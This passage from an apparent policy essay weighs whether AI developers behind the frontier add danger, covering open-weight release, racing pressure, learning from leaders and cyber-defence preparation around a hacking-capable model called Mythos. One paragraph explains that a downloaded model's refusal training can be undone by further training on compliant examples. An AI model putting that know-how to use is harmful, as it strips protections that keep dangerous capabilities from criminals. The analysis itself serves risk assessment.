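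That defence is weaker the longer the competitor would have taken to build a similar model. Epoch estimates that Mythos was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 in exploiting flaws. So if Anthropic had never built Mythos, the world might have had very roughly four more months before facing a model like it, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be close to zero. The defence is also weaker if the competitor is hurrying only because Anthropic is.

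### Copies that nobody can recall

The strongest case against laggards concerns open-weight models. When people use a closed model, their requests go through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix weaknesses. A person who downloads a model avoids all of this. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which the person can undo by training it further on examples in which it complies. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, may hold up better because the model lacks some of the knowledge, but a determined user could try to teach it the missing material.

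The problem gets worse over time. Suppose the leader in the example withdraws its model after a year, while the laggard releases its model's parameters and that model's chance of a serious failure stays at 8 percent a year. The chance that the laggard's model fails at least once is 15 percent over two years, 22 percent over three and 34 percent over five. It becomes the more dangerous of the two in the third year, when its total chance of failure passes 18 percent. In reality the yearly chance might fall as defences improve, or rise as people find new uses for the model.

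Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on average and by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so people can eventually download many of the capabilities that the leaders once kept behind safeguards. With the cybersecurity lag, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos was unusually far ahead at hacking.

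Openness also has benefits. Companies that Anthropic did not choose for Project Glasswing can use an open model to check their own software. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Mistral told Axios that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Open models reduce that concentration of power, which the formula leaves out. But a developer could accept Mistral's argument for open release in general and still hold back a model that is unusually good at hacking.

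### Pressure from behind

A laggard can also add to the danger by making the leader hurry. If pressure from the laggard in the example raises the leader's chance of failure from 2 to 3 percent, expected harm rises by $90 million, which is more than the $80 million from the laggard's own model. The leader would cause this extra harm, but only because of the laggard's pressure.

It is hard to tell how much of the competitive pressure on leaders comes from laggards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear that restraint means losing the lead, but its main example involves two leaders. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic would have faced that pressure even if every laggard had left the market.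 Laggards matter more in politics, where American officials cite Chinese developers as a reason not to pause AI development.

### The advantages of coming second

Laggards can learn from the leaders' mistakes. Anthropic had to work out for itself how to check a model like Mythos before its staff used it, but a developer that reaches the same level later can copy the tests and look for the same failures. Z.ai and Moonshot held back some hacking ability in August and October, after Mythos had shown how dangerous such ability could be, but this doesn't prove they learned from Anthropic.

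This advantage disappears if the leaders keep their findings secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could accelerate other developers. The same information might help a laggard both recognise a danger and catch up. A laggard may also ignore published tests, and defences that run on a server can't protect a model that has been downloaded.

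Society also has time to prepare before developers behind the frontier catch up. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations after Mythos became available to defenders. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of the rise probably came from extra spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, but later attackers can't exploit a fixed flaw on systems that have the fix. Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when used on curl, which is some of the world's most heavily checked software and had already been checked with several AI tools. Attackers with a new model have much less to exploit in software that defenders have already checked this thoroughly.

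Preparation fails when people don't install the fixes, and a published fix can even help an attacker, as the Firefox test of GLM-5.3 showed. Preparation also fails for dangers that have no quick fix, such as a new virus. The same delay may allow less preparation than it used to. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lag gives defenders four months to prepare for progress that used to take nearly eight.

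Finally, a laggard's model adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, which is also the reasoning behind competitor clauses. A fifth open model that can spot simple flaws, for example, probably changes very little. The added danger depends on the strongest model that criminals can already use, which may be much weaker than the strongest model that exists. When Anthropic puts filters on Fable 5 or OpenAI limits Astra's hacking abilities to trusted testers, criminals can't easily get those abilities. The first developer to release the same abilities without protection therefore adds a great deal of danger, even if it is six months behind.

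The open-weight developer closest to the frontier needs to be the most careful, because its models can give criminals capabilities that no other open model offers. If Moonshot released an open model that was better at hacking than any other, criminals would gain almost nothing from a Mistral model that was weaker at everything, even if Mistral had tested it less.
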